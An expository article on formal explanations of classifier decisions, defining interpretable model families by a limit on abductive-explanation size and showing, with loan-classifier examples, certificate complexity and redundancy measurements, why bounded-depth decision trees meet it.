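# Defining interpretable model families by a limit on explanation size, and why shallow decision trees are the standard example

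## What does it mean to explain one decision of a classifier?

Interpretable machine learning studies models whose decisions people can follow. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) give the usual motive in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, which is that people want to know the reasons for a decision when a model is used to turn down a loan, diagnose an illness or filter job applications. "Interpretable" has no agreed definition, and most researchers treat it as subjective, as Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) note in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*.

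*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) defines a family of models as interpretable if some fixed number of features is always enough to explain any decision of any model in the family. According to the paper, decision trees of small bounded depth are the only commonly used family that meets this definition. Both the definition and the claim about decision trees depend on exactly what it means to explain a single decision, which a toy example can show.

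### A loan classifier with four features

A classifier is a function that takes a case, described by input variables called features, and returns a class. Suppose a lender records four yes/no features for each applicant: *income* (the applicant has a steady income), *debt* (the applicant has an unpaid debt), *guarantor* (someone has agreed to repay if the applicant cannot) and *home* (the applicant owns a home). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, each applicant is a string of four bits, so there are 16 possible applicants. The classifier, written κ, maps each of them to 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse). With n such features, it is a function κ : {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}.

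The lender approves anyone with a steady income and no unpaid debt, approves anyone with a guarantor and a home, and refuses everybody else:

κ = (income ∧ ¬debt) ∨ (guarantor ∧ home)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A literal is a feature or its negation, such as *home* or ¬*debt*. A term is a conjunction (an "and") of literals. A formula that joins terms by "or" is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. The lender's rule is a DNF with two terms of two literals each.

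One can also write the same function as a decision tree, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time:

```
income?
├─ no:  guarantor?
│       ├─ no:  refuse
│       └─ yes: home?
│               ├─ no:  refuse
│               └─ yes: approve
└─ yes: debt?
        ├─ no:  approve
        └─ yes: guarantor?
                ├─ no:  refuse
                └─ yes: home?
                        ├─ no:  refuse
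                        └─ yes: approve
```

The top test is the root, and the endpoints are leaves. Each applicant follows one path from the root to a leaf, and the leaf gives the class. The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path, which is four here.

### Features that force the decision

Take an applicant, Mara, with a steady income, no debt, a guarantor and no home. The lender approves her. Why? The natural answer is that she has an income and no debt, and that this is enough. The definition of an abductive explanation makes "enough" precise. Let v be the input in question. A weak abductive explanation of the decision κ(v) is a set A of features such that

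for every input x, if x agrees with v on all features in A, then κ(x) = κ(v).

An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a weak one that contains nothing superfluous: no proper subset of A still has the property.

If we fix Mara's answers on *income* and *debt* and let the other two vary, all four resulting applicants get the loan, because the first term of the formula is already true. So {income, debt} is a weak AXp. We can't drop *income*, because the lender refuses an applicant who has no income but otherwise matches Mara (no debt, a guarantor and no home). Dropping *debt* fails in the same way. So {income, debt} is an AXp, and it is the only one. The set {income, debt, guarantor} also forces approval, but it is only a weak AXp because the guarantor is unnecessary.

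Tomas has a steady income, an unpaid debt, no guarantor and no home, and the lender refuses him. Approval requires one of the two terms to be true, so a refusal is guaranteed only when a false literal is fixed in each term. Only ¬*debt* is false for him in the first term, but both literals are false in the second, so he has two AXps, {debt, guarantor} and {debt, home}. Neither contains his income, although his path through the tree begins by testing it.

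An AXp is minimal because no feature can be removed from it, but it may not be the smallest AXp for that decision. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Certification with an NP oracle*, use a standard function to show how large the difference can be. In a version with eleven features, three of them, read as a binary number, point to one of the other eight, and the class is the value of that feature. Suppose all eight are 1. They form an AXp, since the output is then 1 whichever feature is selected, and letting any one of them vary would break the guarantee. But the three pointer features and the one they select also suffice, so the same decision has an AXp of size four as well as one of size eight. A limit on explanation size therefore has to apply to the shortest explanation of a decision, since a decision with a short explanation may also have long ones.

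### Features that could change it

Tomas may care less about why the lender refused him than about what would get him the loan. A weak contrastive explanation of κ(v) is a set C of features such that

some input x agrees with v on all features outside C and has κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a weak CXp with no proper subset that is also a weak CXp. If Tomas pays off his debt and nothing else changes, the first term becomes true, so {debt} is a CXp. If he keeps the debt, he needs both a guarantor and a home, so {guarantor, home} is another.

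| | Mara | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| income, debt, guarantor, home | yes, no, yes, no | yes, yes, no, no |
| decision | approve | refuse |
| AXps | {income, debt} | {debt, guarantor}, {debt, home} |
| CXps | {income}, {debt} | {debt}, {guarantor, home} |

The definitions differ in one quantifier, which is "every input" for an AXp and "some input" for a CXp. An AXp therefore holds whatever values the remaining features take. A CXp describes a change that works if the other features stay the same. If Tomas pays off his debt but loses his job in the meantime, he still gets no loan.

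The AXps are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every CXp, and the same holds with AXps and CXps exchanged. If an AXp shared no feature with some CXp, one could flip the decision by changing only the features in the CXp. This is impossible, because fixing the AXp's features guarantees the decision. Conversely, suppose a set shares a feature with every CXp. Any change that flips the decision must change all the features of some CXp, so it changes at least one feature in the set. Fixing the set therefore guarantees the decision, which makes it a weak AXp, and the minimal sets of this kind are the AXps. In Tomas's row of the table, the CXps are {debt} and {guarantor, home}, so each AXp consists of *debt* and one of the other two features.

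### Sets of features and lists of weights

Many explanation tools return a number for each feature instead of a set. SHAP, the best known of them, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For Mara, SHAP treats all 16 applicants as equally likely and reveals her answers one at a time. Each feature's score is the change in the average output when its answer is revealed, averaged over all orders of revealing. Her scores are about +0.32 for *income*, +0.32 for *debt*, +0.07 for *guarantor* and −0.14 for *home*.

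The ranking is reasonable, but a reader cannot tell from these numbers whether the top two features are enough by themselves, or whether Mara would lose the loan if her guarantor withdrew. The AXp shows that her income and debt are enough, so neither of the other features can change the decision. The minus sign beside *home* is therefore misleading, because it looks like a weakness in her application.

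Weights can also misrepresent which features determine the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with three features and the outputs 0, 1, 4 and 7. Whenever the first feature is 1, the output is 1, and the only AXp for such an input is the first feature alone. Yet its SHAP score is 0, because its effects on the average output cancel over all the orders in which the features can be revealed. For example, revealing it first lowers the average from 17/12 to 1, but revealing it after the third feature raises the average from 1/2 to 1. The other two features, which are not in the AXp, get scores of about 0.08 and −0.5.

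The cancellation depends on the arbitrary numbers chosen to stand for the classes. But Létoffé and colleagues also give examples of misleading SHAP scores with continuous, real-valued outputs, where the numbers mean something. All these examples are constructed, so they show that SHAP scores can mislead, but not how often they do.

Their proposed repair builds the weights from the guarantees, giving a set of features the value 1 if it is a weak AXp and 0 otherwise, and then computes Shapley values as before. For Tomas this yields 2/3 for *debt*, 1/6 each for *guarantor* and *home*, and 0 for *income*. These weights are sensible, but the reader still has to look at the sets to learn that *debt* suffices with either *guarantor* or *home*, and that *guarantor* and *home* do not suffice without *debt*.

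The guarantee in an AXp is only about the classifier's output and doesn't show whether the lender's rule is fair or sound. It must also hold for every combination of answers, including combinations that never occur. Suppose nobody with an unpaid debt ever finds a guarantor. Among real applicants, *debt* alone would then be enough to guarantee Tomas's refusal, but the definition still requires a second feature. Some researchers have extended the definition to account for such background knowledge.

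### Where the notion comes from

The idea entered machine learning with *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018). The paper observes that a yes/no classifier with discrete features computes a definite function, however it is implemented, and that one can reason about this function directly. It looks for a smallest set of features that, once fixed, keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take. It calls this set a PI-explanation, after the prime implicants of Boolean logic, which are minimal terms that make a formula true.

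Their running example is a college admissions classifier with four yes/no features. It admits a first-time applicant who has work experience and good grades and passed the entrance exam. This decision has three explanations: experience and grades; experience, exam and first-time status; and grades, exam and first-time status.

Later that year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same kind of explanation through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the classifier's output and the hypotheses are the feature values. They objected that most earlier methods relied on heuristics and did not guarantee that an explanation was close to minimal. They wrote the model as a set of logical or arithmetic constraints, so that a solver could check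 whether a given set of feature values forces the output, and they applied this to neural networks. An abductive explanation (AXp) is also called a "sufficient reason".

Complexity theorists were studying the same object long before, as part of the question of how many bits of an input one must know to be sure of a function's value. They call a set of bits that determines the value, together with the values of those bits, a certificate. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) already treats certificates as a standard notion. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial assignment such that every completion gives the same function value, which is nearly word for word the definition of a weak AXp. An AXp is a certificate from which no bit can be removed without leaving the value undetermined.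 More than two decades of theorems about certificates therefore apply directly to explanations.

### Whether a short explanation exists, and whether one can find it

Each of the 16 loan applicants has an AXp of two features. For an approved applicant, the features in a true term form one. For a refused applicant, the features of one false literal from each term do. This is a property of the function κ and doesn't depend on whether anyone knows how to find the explanations.

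Cooper and colleagues use *interpretability* to mean that short explanations exist, and *explainability* to mean that an algorithm can find an explanation efficiently. Other authors use the two words loosely or interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because a classifier can have either property without the other.

A lender might check n possible grounds for approval and approve anyone who meets at least one. Naming one ground the applicant met is enough to explain an approval, but explaining a refusal requires listing all n as unmet, because meeting any omitted ground would have led to approval. This list is trivial to compute, but with n = 50 it is too long to be of much use to the applicant.

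Trained models can also have long explanations. Shih and colleagues took a simple probabilistic classifier that predicts, with 91% accuracy, the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. They were able to compute every explanation of its decisions, but even the shortest contain nine votes and the longest contain 13, so no decision follows from fewer than nine of the 16 votes.

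Short certificates can also exist but be hard to find. Blanc and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can reliably find them for arbitrary functions, even when every input has one. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.) Full access to a model's internals does not remove the difficulty. Ordyniak and colleagues find that some kinds of explanation require a prohibitive amount of computation even for models made of plain if-then rules.

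## How does a limit on explanation size become a property of a whole family?

Set aside the cost of finding explanations and consider only whether short ones exist. That is a question about one decision of one classifier. Cooper and colleagues turn it into a property of a family in two steps:

1. A classifier κ is *k-AXp-interpretable*, for a natural number k, if every input has at least one AXp of at most k features.
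2. A family of classifiers is *interpretable* if there is a constant k such that every classifier in the family is k-AXp-interpretable.

With the first step written into the second, the condition on a family is that

there is a number k such that, for every classifier κ in the family and every input v, some AXp of κ(v) has at most k features.

The loan classifier is 2-AXp-interpretable, because each of the 16 applicants has an AXp of two features. It is not 1-AXp-interpretable, because none of Mara's answers guarantees her approval on its own.

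### One number for every member and every input

We have to choose k before seeing the classifier or the input. Otherwise, every classifier on n features would pass with k = n, because fixing all the features leaves nothing to vary. For the same reason, any family with a cap on the number of features passes. For example, there are 65,536 ways to divide the 16 loan applicants into approvals and refusals, most of them senseless, and the family of all 65,536 classifiers is interpretable with k = 4. The definition is therefore a meaningful test only for families with no limit on n, such as all decision trees of depth 4. A single tree of this depth tests at most 15 features, but the data it picks them from can have any number of features.

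The lender who approves anyone meeting at least one of n grounds becomes a family if we include one lender for each n. Each lender meets the limit for some k, but the family as a whole fails because, whatever k we fix in advance, it contains a lender with k + 1 grounds, who needs k + 1 features to explain a refusal.

The requirement that the limit hold for every input is just as strict, because it applies regardless of how often each input occurs. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who meet all of 20 conditions. Of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, all but one have an AXp with a single feature, which can be any condition the applicant fails. The exception is the input that meets all 20 conditions, whose only AXp contains all 20 features. Because of that one input, the classifier is not even 19-AXp-interpretable. The input may still be common in practice, since every approved applicant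 has it and they could be half the people who apply.

The definition also leaves the size of k open. Cooper and colleagues want explanations "small enough to be easily understood by a human user", but a family that needs 500 features per explanation still meets the definition, with k = 500. The definition excludes explanations that grow without limit as the classifiers get more features. Whoever applies it has to judge how many features a person can cope with. Cooper and colleagues use values of k from 2 to 6 in their experiments.

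### One short explanation per input is enough

An input may have long AXps as well, as in the example with the pointer features, so long as it has a short one. Suppose a lender uses different tests for companies and for private borrowers. Let x mean that the applicant is a company, let a₁ and a₂ be the tests for companies, and let b₁ and b₂ be the tests for private borrowers:

g = (x ∧ a₁ ∧ a₂) ∨ (¬x ∧ b₁ ∧ b₂)

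When all five features are true, the applicant is a company that would pass both sets of tests. One AXp for this input is {x, a₁, a₂}. But {a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂} also guarantees approval, because an applicant who passes all four tests gets the loan whether or not it is a company. None of the four can be dropped, since the lender would refuse some applicant who passes the other three tests but fails that one. So the same decision has an AXp of size three and another of size four.

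The classifier g is still 3-AXp-interpretable. Every approval has an AXp made up of x and the two tests that apply, and every refusal has one made up of x and a failed test. If the definition required every AXp to be short, g would need k = 4. For families, this stricter definition would raise k, but the same families would qualify. This is because a k-AXp-interpretable classifier depends on at most kᵏ⁺¹ features, which follows from a bound that Cooper and colleagues prove on the number of terms. An AXp contains only features that the classifier depends on, so no AXp can have more than kᵏ⁺¹ features.

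A classifier can have a long explanation and still be expressible as a DNF with only short terms. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, studied which classifiers a computer can learn efficiently from examples, including k-DNFs, whose terms have at most k literals each. His argument used prime implicants. A prime implicant of κ is an AXp of an approval, written as a term. Rivest took it as a fact that a function with a prime implicant of size t has no k-DNF for any k below t. The classifier g is a counterexample because a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ b₁ ∧ b₂ is a prime implicant of size four, while the formula for g is a 3-DNF.

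Six years later, Kohavi and Benson (1993) published a correction in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, with a counterexample of the same kind that they credit to Shai Halevi. They repaired the claim by restricting it to *essential* prime implicants. A prime implicant is essential if, for some input, it is the only one that is true. In g, the term x ∧ a₁ ∧ a₂ is essential. If a company passes the tests in this term and would fail both of the others, its only AXp is {x, a₁, a₂}. The term with four tests is not essential, because whenever it is true, one of the two shorter terms is also true. The theorem Rivest wanted to prove still holds, and Kohavi and Benson derived it from a stronger one.

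### Short AXps bring short CXps with them

Cooper and colleagues introduce their idea by requiring each decision to have both a short AXp and a short CXp. Their definition mentions only AXps because if every decision has a short AXp, every decision also has a short CXp.

To see why, suppose κ is k-AXp-interpretable and take any input v. If κ is constant, no decision can change, and Cooper and colleagues treat this case as meeting the condition by convention. Otherwise some input w gets the other class, and κ(w) has an AXp A with at most k features. Replacing v's values on A with those of w, and leaving the rest of v unchanged, gives an input that agrees with w on A. Since A guarantees w's class, this change flips the decision, so A is a weak CXp of κ(v). Some subset of A is therefore a CXp, and it has at most k features.

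The loan example illustrates the proof. Mara's approval has the AXp {income, debt}, so the lender must also approve Tomas if we give him her answers to these two questions. He already has an income, so only his debt answer changes, and {debt} is therefore one of his CXps.

The proof uses an AXp of an input in the other class, so a short AXp for v alone would not be enough. Someone who meets all n grounds of the any-ground lender has n AXps of one feature each. Her only CXp contains all n features, because she would have to lose every ground before the lender refused her. Her CXp can be this long because the lender's refusals also have long AXps.

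Cooper and colleagues show that the converse of the result fails, using parity, the function that returns 1 if an even number of its n features are 1. Changing any single feature flips the output, so every input has CXps of size one. But the values of n − 1 features don't determine the output, so the only AXp contains all n. A bank that decided by parity could tell every refused customer about a single change that would reverse the decision, but the only reason it could give for the refusal would be the customer's whole file. A definition that limited only the size of CXps would admit parity for every n, with k = 1.

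### Why both classes need short terms

For classifiers with yes/no features, Cooper and colleagues translate the condition on explanations into a condition on formulas. A classifier κ is k-AXp-interpretable if and only if both κ and its complement ¬κ, which swaps the two classes, can be written as k-DNFs.

Suppose first that κ and ¬κ can both be written as k-DNFs. If κ(v) = 1, some term in the k-DNF for κ is true for v. Fixing the features in that term to their values in v keeps the term true, so these features form a weak AXp of size at most k, and some subset of them is an AXp. If κ(v) = 0, the same argument works with the k-DNF for ¬κ.

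Now suppose κ is k-AXp-interpretable. Each input that κ approves then has an AXp of at most k features, and the input's values on those features form a term. Joining these terms by "or" gives a k-DNF for κ. Every approved input makes its own term true, and no refused input makes any term true, because each term guarantees approval. The same procedure on the refused inputs gives a k-DNF for ¬κ.

The loan classifier came as a 2-DNF. Its complement is one too:

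¬κ = (¬income ∧ ¬guarantor) ∨ (¬income ∧ ¬home) ∨ (debt ∧ ¬guarantor) ∨ (debt ∧ ¬home)

These four terms are the lender's only reasons for refusing anyone, and the last two are Tomas's two AXps. Each reason for refusal must contradict each reason for approval on at least one feature, since otherwise someone could satisfy both at once. For example, *debt* ∧ ¬*home* contradicts *income* ∧ ¬*debt* on *debt*, and *guarantor* ∧ *home* on *home*.

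Both κ and its complement need a short DNF. The lender with n conditions computes κ = x₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ. The complement is ¬x₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬xₙ, a 1-DNF, so every refusal has a one-feature explanation. But κ has no DNF with terms shorter than n, because a shorter term would also be true for someone who fails a condition it leaves out.

Cooper and colleagues assume that both kinds of decision need explaining. That is debatable for loans. If only refused applicants ask for reasons, this lender explains its decisions well enough, although an auditor may well want to know why a bank approved a bad debt. A diagnosis of "healthy" needs a justification as much as a diagnosis of "ill" does.

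There is another way to write the double condition. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, joins clauses by "and". In a k-CNF each clause has at most k literals. Negating a k-DNF turns every "and" into "or", every "or" into "and" and every literal into its opposite, so the negations of k-DNFs are exactly the k-CNFs, as Rivest notes. The complement of κ is therefore a k-DNF exactly when κ is a k-CNF, and the k-AXp-interpretable classifiers are those in the intersection of k-CNF and k-DNF. Rivest had already placed decision trees of depth k in this intersection in 1987. The loan rule as a 2-CNF is

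κ = (income ∨ guarantor) ∧ (income ∨ home) ∧ (¬debt ∨ guarantor) ∧ (¬debt ∨ home)

A lender with a k-AXp-interpretable rule could publish it as a DNF, a list of grounds that are each enough for approval, or as a CNF, a list of requirements, all of which the applicant must meet. No entry on either list would mention more than k features.

The definition also makes sense for features with many values, but the translation into DNFs needs yes/no features. Cooper and colleagues remark that most of their results carry over if one first splits each feature into several yes/no features. The number of features an explanation uses then depends on the split. For example, "age between 30 and 40" uses one feature of the original data, but two if the yes/no features are "over 30" and "over 40".

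### The same number in complexity theory

The smallest k for which a classifier qualifies is an old acquaintance of complexity theorists, who call it certificate complexity. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, define it in two stages. For a function f and an input v, take the size of the smallest certificate:

C(f, v) = min { |S| : f(y) = f(v) for every y that agrees with v on S }

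Let C(f, v) be the size of the smallest abductive explanation (AXp) for classifier f on input v, and let C(f) be the maximum of C(f, v) over all inputs v. The definition uses the smallest explanation because one short explanation per input is enough, and the maximum because every input must have one. A classifier f is k-AXp-interpretable exactly when C(f) ≤ k, and a family is interpretable exactly when a single constant bounds C(f) for every classifier f in it.

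Beame and Birnbaum (2008), in *Decision Trees, Certificate Complexity, and Håstad's Switching Lemma*, write C₁ for the worst-case certificate size among inputs with output 1 and C₀ for the worst-case certificate size among inputs with output 0. C is the larger of the two. C₁ equals the length of the longest term in a DNF for f, when the DNF is chosen to make that length as small as possible. C₀ is the corresponding length for clauses in a CNF.

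*Decision Trees* (Arora and Barak, 2006), a draft textbook chapter, gives two further examples. The first is a circuit with alternating layers of AND gates and OR gates, each with two inputs. Proving that an AND gate outputs 1 requires proving that both inputs are 1, but for an OR gate one input is enough, so only every other layer doubles the size of the certificate. The second is a function that takes a network of m points, with one feature for each possible link, and returns 1 if the network is connected. A set of m − 1 links that joins all the points proves that the network is connected. Proving that it is disconnected requires showing that every possible link between two parts of the network is missing, and there can be about m²/4 such links.

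| Function | C₁ | C₀ | Does C stay below a constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| loan classifier | 2 | 2 | single function, C = 2 |
| g (companies and private borrowers) | 3 | 2 | single function, C = 3 |
| AND of n features | n | 1 | no |
| OR of n features | 1 | n | no |
| parity of n features | n | n | no |
| alternating AND/OR circuit, n features | about √n | about √n | no |
| connectivity of m points | m − 1 | about m²/4 | no |

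In an alternating circuit with ten layers and 1,024 input features, 32 features, or about 3% of the input, are always enough to explain a decision. Many people would call that a good explanation. But the family doesn't qualify as interpretable, because this number is √n for n input features, which grows without limit.

Kayal and colleagues arrive at the same number from a checking task. A checker reads the features of an unknown input one at a time and compares them with a known input z. It must accept if the input is z, must reject if the input belongs to the other class, and may give either answer on any other input. The number of features it must read, for the worst z, is exactly C. Choosing the features at random does not lower this number if the checker must never make a mistake. Reaching C from such a different starting point suggests that the measure is more than an artefact of how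 Cooper and colleagues phrased their definition. As Cooper and colleagues point out, however, little seems to be known about the structure of functions whose certificate complexity is a small constant, which are the functions that matter here.

### Other formal definitions

Cooper and colleagues' definition is not the accepted one. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as "an open question". *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes defining interpretability in terms of structure-preserving transformations, and one of its conditions is that the model comes from a class the intended user can reason about. Cooper and colleagues' definition counts only features and does not refer to a user. Two other mathematical proposals are easier to compare with it.

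Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decision. They call one class of models strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question falls into a lower complexity class for the first than for the second. This assumes, as most theorists do, that the complexity classes really differ. They compare three kinds of model, and the first column of results below is for decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may merge again.

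| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes flip the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer features force the decision? | NP-complete | polynomial time | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give class 1? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

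Neural networks never do better than the other models, which fits the common view that they are hard to interpret. But on the second row's question about short AXps, linear models do better than trees. The problem is NP-complete even for decision trees without merging branches, whereas for a linear model one can rank the features by how strongly each pushes towards the decision and check whether the top k are enough.

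Cooper and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, counting shallow trees as interpretable and linear models as not. The AND of n features shows how both groups can be right. It is a linear model (it approves if the features sum to n), and the ranking method quickly finds the smallest explanation of an approval, which has n features. This meets Barceló and colleagues' standard because the explanation is quick to compute, but fails Cooper and colleagues' standard because it is too long to use. Barceló and colleagues measure what Cooper and colleagues call explainability, and their hardness result for trees also depends on allowing unlimited depth. If the depth is at most k, one can try every set of up to k features, which takes polynomial time for a fixed k.

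The approach of Barceló and colleagues can rank two models even when neither meets the size limit. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, they show that, for the question about changes, neural networks of a restricted type are strictly more interpretable with 6 layers than with 36. A drawback is that the ranking depends on the question, as the table shows. They present their work as a test of whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with folk wisdom, and they don't claim to have found the right notion.

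In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) want to explain a classifier as a whole, so they ask how well a decision tree built from a given set of simple tests can imitate it. The classifier is *approximable* if, for every data distribution and every error rate above zero, some finite tree achieves that error rate. It is *interpretable* if, in addition, the depth such a tree needs has a limit that depends only on the error rate, at least once the error rate is small enough.

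Bressan and colleagues give the example of a disk in the plane. If the tests are parallel lines, no tree can separate the inside from the outside. With lines in any direction, a tree can come as close as one likes, but it needs more and more depth as the data concentrate around the rim. If no data fall within some gap around the rim, a polygon fits into the gap, and a tree of fixed depth is always enough. Bressan and colleagues prove that these are the only three cases for any reasonably simple set of tests. If any limit on depth exists, then a constant limit works for every distribution and every error rate.

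Bressan and colleagues build trees into their definition because people usually regard them as the model case of interpretability, though the theorem extends to other measures of complexity, such as circuit size. Cooper and colleagues' definition doesn't mention trees, so the fact that shallow trees satisfy it is informative. But Bressan and colleagues' definition makes the choice of features more explicit, because it requires stating which tests a tree may use. With a limit on explanation size, it is easy to forget how much depends on that choice. For example, parity exceeds any fixed limit as n grows, but if the data include an extra column that records the parity, a classifier that reads this column has explanations of one feature.

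For yes/no features, the two definitions admit the same families and differ only in the constant, provided that one depth d serves the whole family and the tests are single features. Applied to a single classifier, the condition of Bressan and colleagues excludes nothing, just as k = n excludes nothing, because a tree of depth n can compute any function of n features. With a shared depth d, if all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely and the error rate has to be below 1/2ⁿ, the tree can't make any mistakes. Every member of the family is then exactly a tree of depth d, and such trees have AXps of at most d features. In the other direction, Arora and Barak prove that a function with certificate complexity k has an exact tree of depth at most k².

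## Why does a decision tree of bounded depth meet the limit?

A tree of depth d has AXps of at most d features because the path that an input takes through the tree already contains one. The lender with separate tests for companies and private borrowers can illustrate this, since a tree of depth three computes its rule g. As before, x means that the applicant is a company, a₁ and a₂ are the tests for companies, and b₁ and b₂ are the tests for private borrowers:

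```
x?
├─ no:  b₁?
│       ├─ no:  refuse
│       └─ yes: b₂?
│               ├─ no:  refuse
│               └─ yes: approve
└─ yes: a₁?
        ├─ no:  refuse
        └─ yes: a₂?
                ├─ no:  refuse
                └─ yes: approve
```

A company that passes a₁ and fails a₂ follows a path that tests x, a₁ and a₂ and ends at a leaf marked "refuse". Any other applicant with the same three answers reaches the same leaf, whatever its values for b₁ and b₂. So {x, a₁, a₂} guarantees the refusal, which makes it a weak AXp, and some subset of it is an AXp.

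In any decision tree, every input follows exactly one path, and the features tested on that path form a weak AXp of the decision. No path has more tests than the tree's depth, so a classifier with a tree of depth at most k is k-AXp-interpretable. Since k does not depend on the number of features in the data, all trees of depth at most k together form an interpretable family.

The same argument gives the two formulas that the definition requires. Each path to an "approve" leaf is a term of g, and each path to a "refuse" leaf is a term of its complement:

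g = (x ∧ a₁ ∧ a₂) ∨ (¬x ∧ b₁ ∧ b₂)

¬g = (x ∧ ¬a₁) ∨ (x ∧ a₁ ∧ ¬a₂) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬b₁) ∨ (¬x ∧ b₁ ∧ ¬b₂)

Both are 3-DNFs because no path has more than three tests. Rivest made this argument in 1987 to show that decision lists can express everything that trees of the same depth can. His proof needed only the k-DNF, which has one term for each leaf labelled 1, but he added that one clause for each leaf labelled 0 gives a k-CNF. Each clause is the negation of the path to its leaf. For example, the refusal path x ∧ a₁ ∧ ¬a₂ becomes the clause ¬x ∨ ¬a₁ ∨ a₂, which requires a company that passes the first test to pass the second as well.

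### Why trees are the standard example

Proving that every decision has a short explanation requires a proof or a long computation for most kinds of model, but for a tree, one can just count the tests on the longest path. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so the lender could print every possible reason for its decisions on a card with eight lines, and exactly one line would apply to each applicant.

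A limit on depth also treats the two classes alike. Swapping the labels on the leaves turns a tree for κ into a tree for ¬κ of the same depth. Once n exceeds the depth limit, the limit excludes the lender who approves anyone meeting at least one of n grounds, because the lender's tree must test all n grounds before it can refuse anyone.

People who train trees already limit their depth, mainly to stop a tree from fitting noise in the training data, so they can get the guarantee without adopting a new kind of model. Trees also had a reputation for clarity long before anyone defined interpretability formally. Leo Breiman, who co-invented the tree-learning method CART, wrote in 2001 that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+".

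### Is the path the shortest explanation?

The company that passed a₁ and failed a₂ would have been refused whatever its result on a₁, so {x, a₂} is enough to explain the decision. The test of a₁ is on the path only because the tree reaches a₂ through it. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) calls a path *explanation-redundant* if one can drop at least one of its tests and the rest still guarantee the decision. Two of the six paths in the tree above are explanation-redundant.

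The tree for the four-feature loan classifier is worse, because five of its seven paths are redundant and half of the 16 possible applicants follow a redundant one. An applicant with an income, an unpaid debt, a guarantor and a home goes through all four tests, although the guarantor and the home are enough to determine the result. Izza and colleagues use a function of this form, (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄), and find that standard tree learners produce the same tree when trained on all 16 inputs. Removing any node would cause errors, so the redundancy comes from the tree format rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

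The gap between path length and AXp size can grow without limit. With n/2 pairs of features instead of two pairs, some input has a path with n tests and an AXp with two features. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives a stronger example, using the function that the any-ground lender computes. Whatever order the tree tests the n grounds in, an applicant who meets only the last one goes through all n tests, although that ground alone is a sufficient explanation.

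A path also depends on which tree represents the classifier. In the original loan tree, Tomas's path begins with his income. A different tree for the same rule could test debt first and guarantor second, and his path would then end in refusal without testing income. His AXps would be the same for either tree, since they depend only on the function. This matters in practice because trees that compute the same function can make up a significant share of the near-optimal trees for a dataset, as *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) points out.

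### How much redundancy do real trees have?

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in trees from two learning programs. They limited Interpretable AI (IAI), a commercial tool meant to produce interpretable trees, to depth 6. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) had no depth limit but pruned its trees to keep them shallow. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees were redundant. The 2020 paper reports these averages for 80 public datasets, while the 2022 paper reports the same averages for 67.

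The averages hide large differences between datasets. Some examples from the 2020 results:

| Dataset | Learner | Depth | Redundant paths | Possible inputs on redundant paths | Superfluous features on a redundant path (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | IAI | 6 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| adult | IAI | 6 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| adult | ITI | 17 | 75% | 91% | 22% |
| spect | ITI | 6 | 87% | 98% | 65% |
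| pendigits | IAI | 6 | 0% | 0% | – |
| letter | ITI | 46 | 6% | 7% | 9% |

The fifth column counts every possible combination of feature values equally, including combinations that never occur, so it doesn't show how many real cases get a redundant path.

Depth alone does not explain redundancy. The letter tree is 46 tests deep and has few redundant paths, while most paths in the much smaller spect tree are redundant. A low rate of redundancy also does not mean that the AXps are short, because redundancy measures only how far the paths exceed them. A tree for the parity of n features has no redundant paths, since every decision needs all n features.

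In the IAI trees, an average of 17% to 45% of the features on redundant paths are superfluous, for the datasets listed. On a path with at most six features, that is usually one or two. Deeper trees have more superfluous features to remove. For an insurance dataset, Izza and colleagues found paths of ten tests with AXps of two to four features. They also inspected a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease by hand and found that at least ten of the 19 tests on one path were superfluous.

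These figures probably understate how much longer paths are than the shortest explanations, because they come from a search that covers only the features on the path and stops at the first AXp found, which may not be the shortest. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has an income and no debt, and also anyone who has a guarantor. If the tree tests income and debt first, an applicant who meets all three conditions gets a path with only those two features. Neither can be dropped, so the path counts as free of redundancy, even though the guarantor alone would have been enough to explain the approval.

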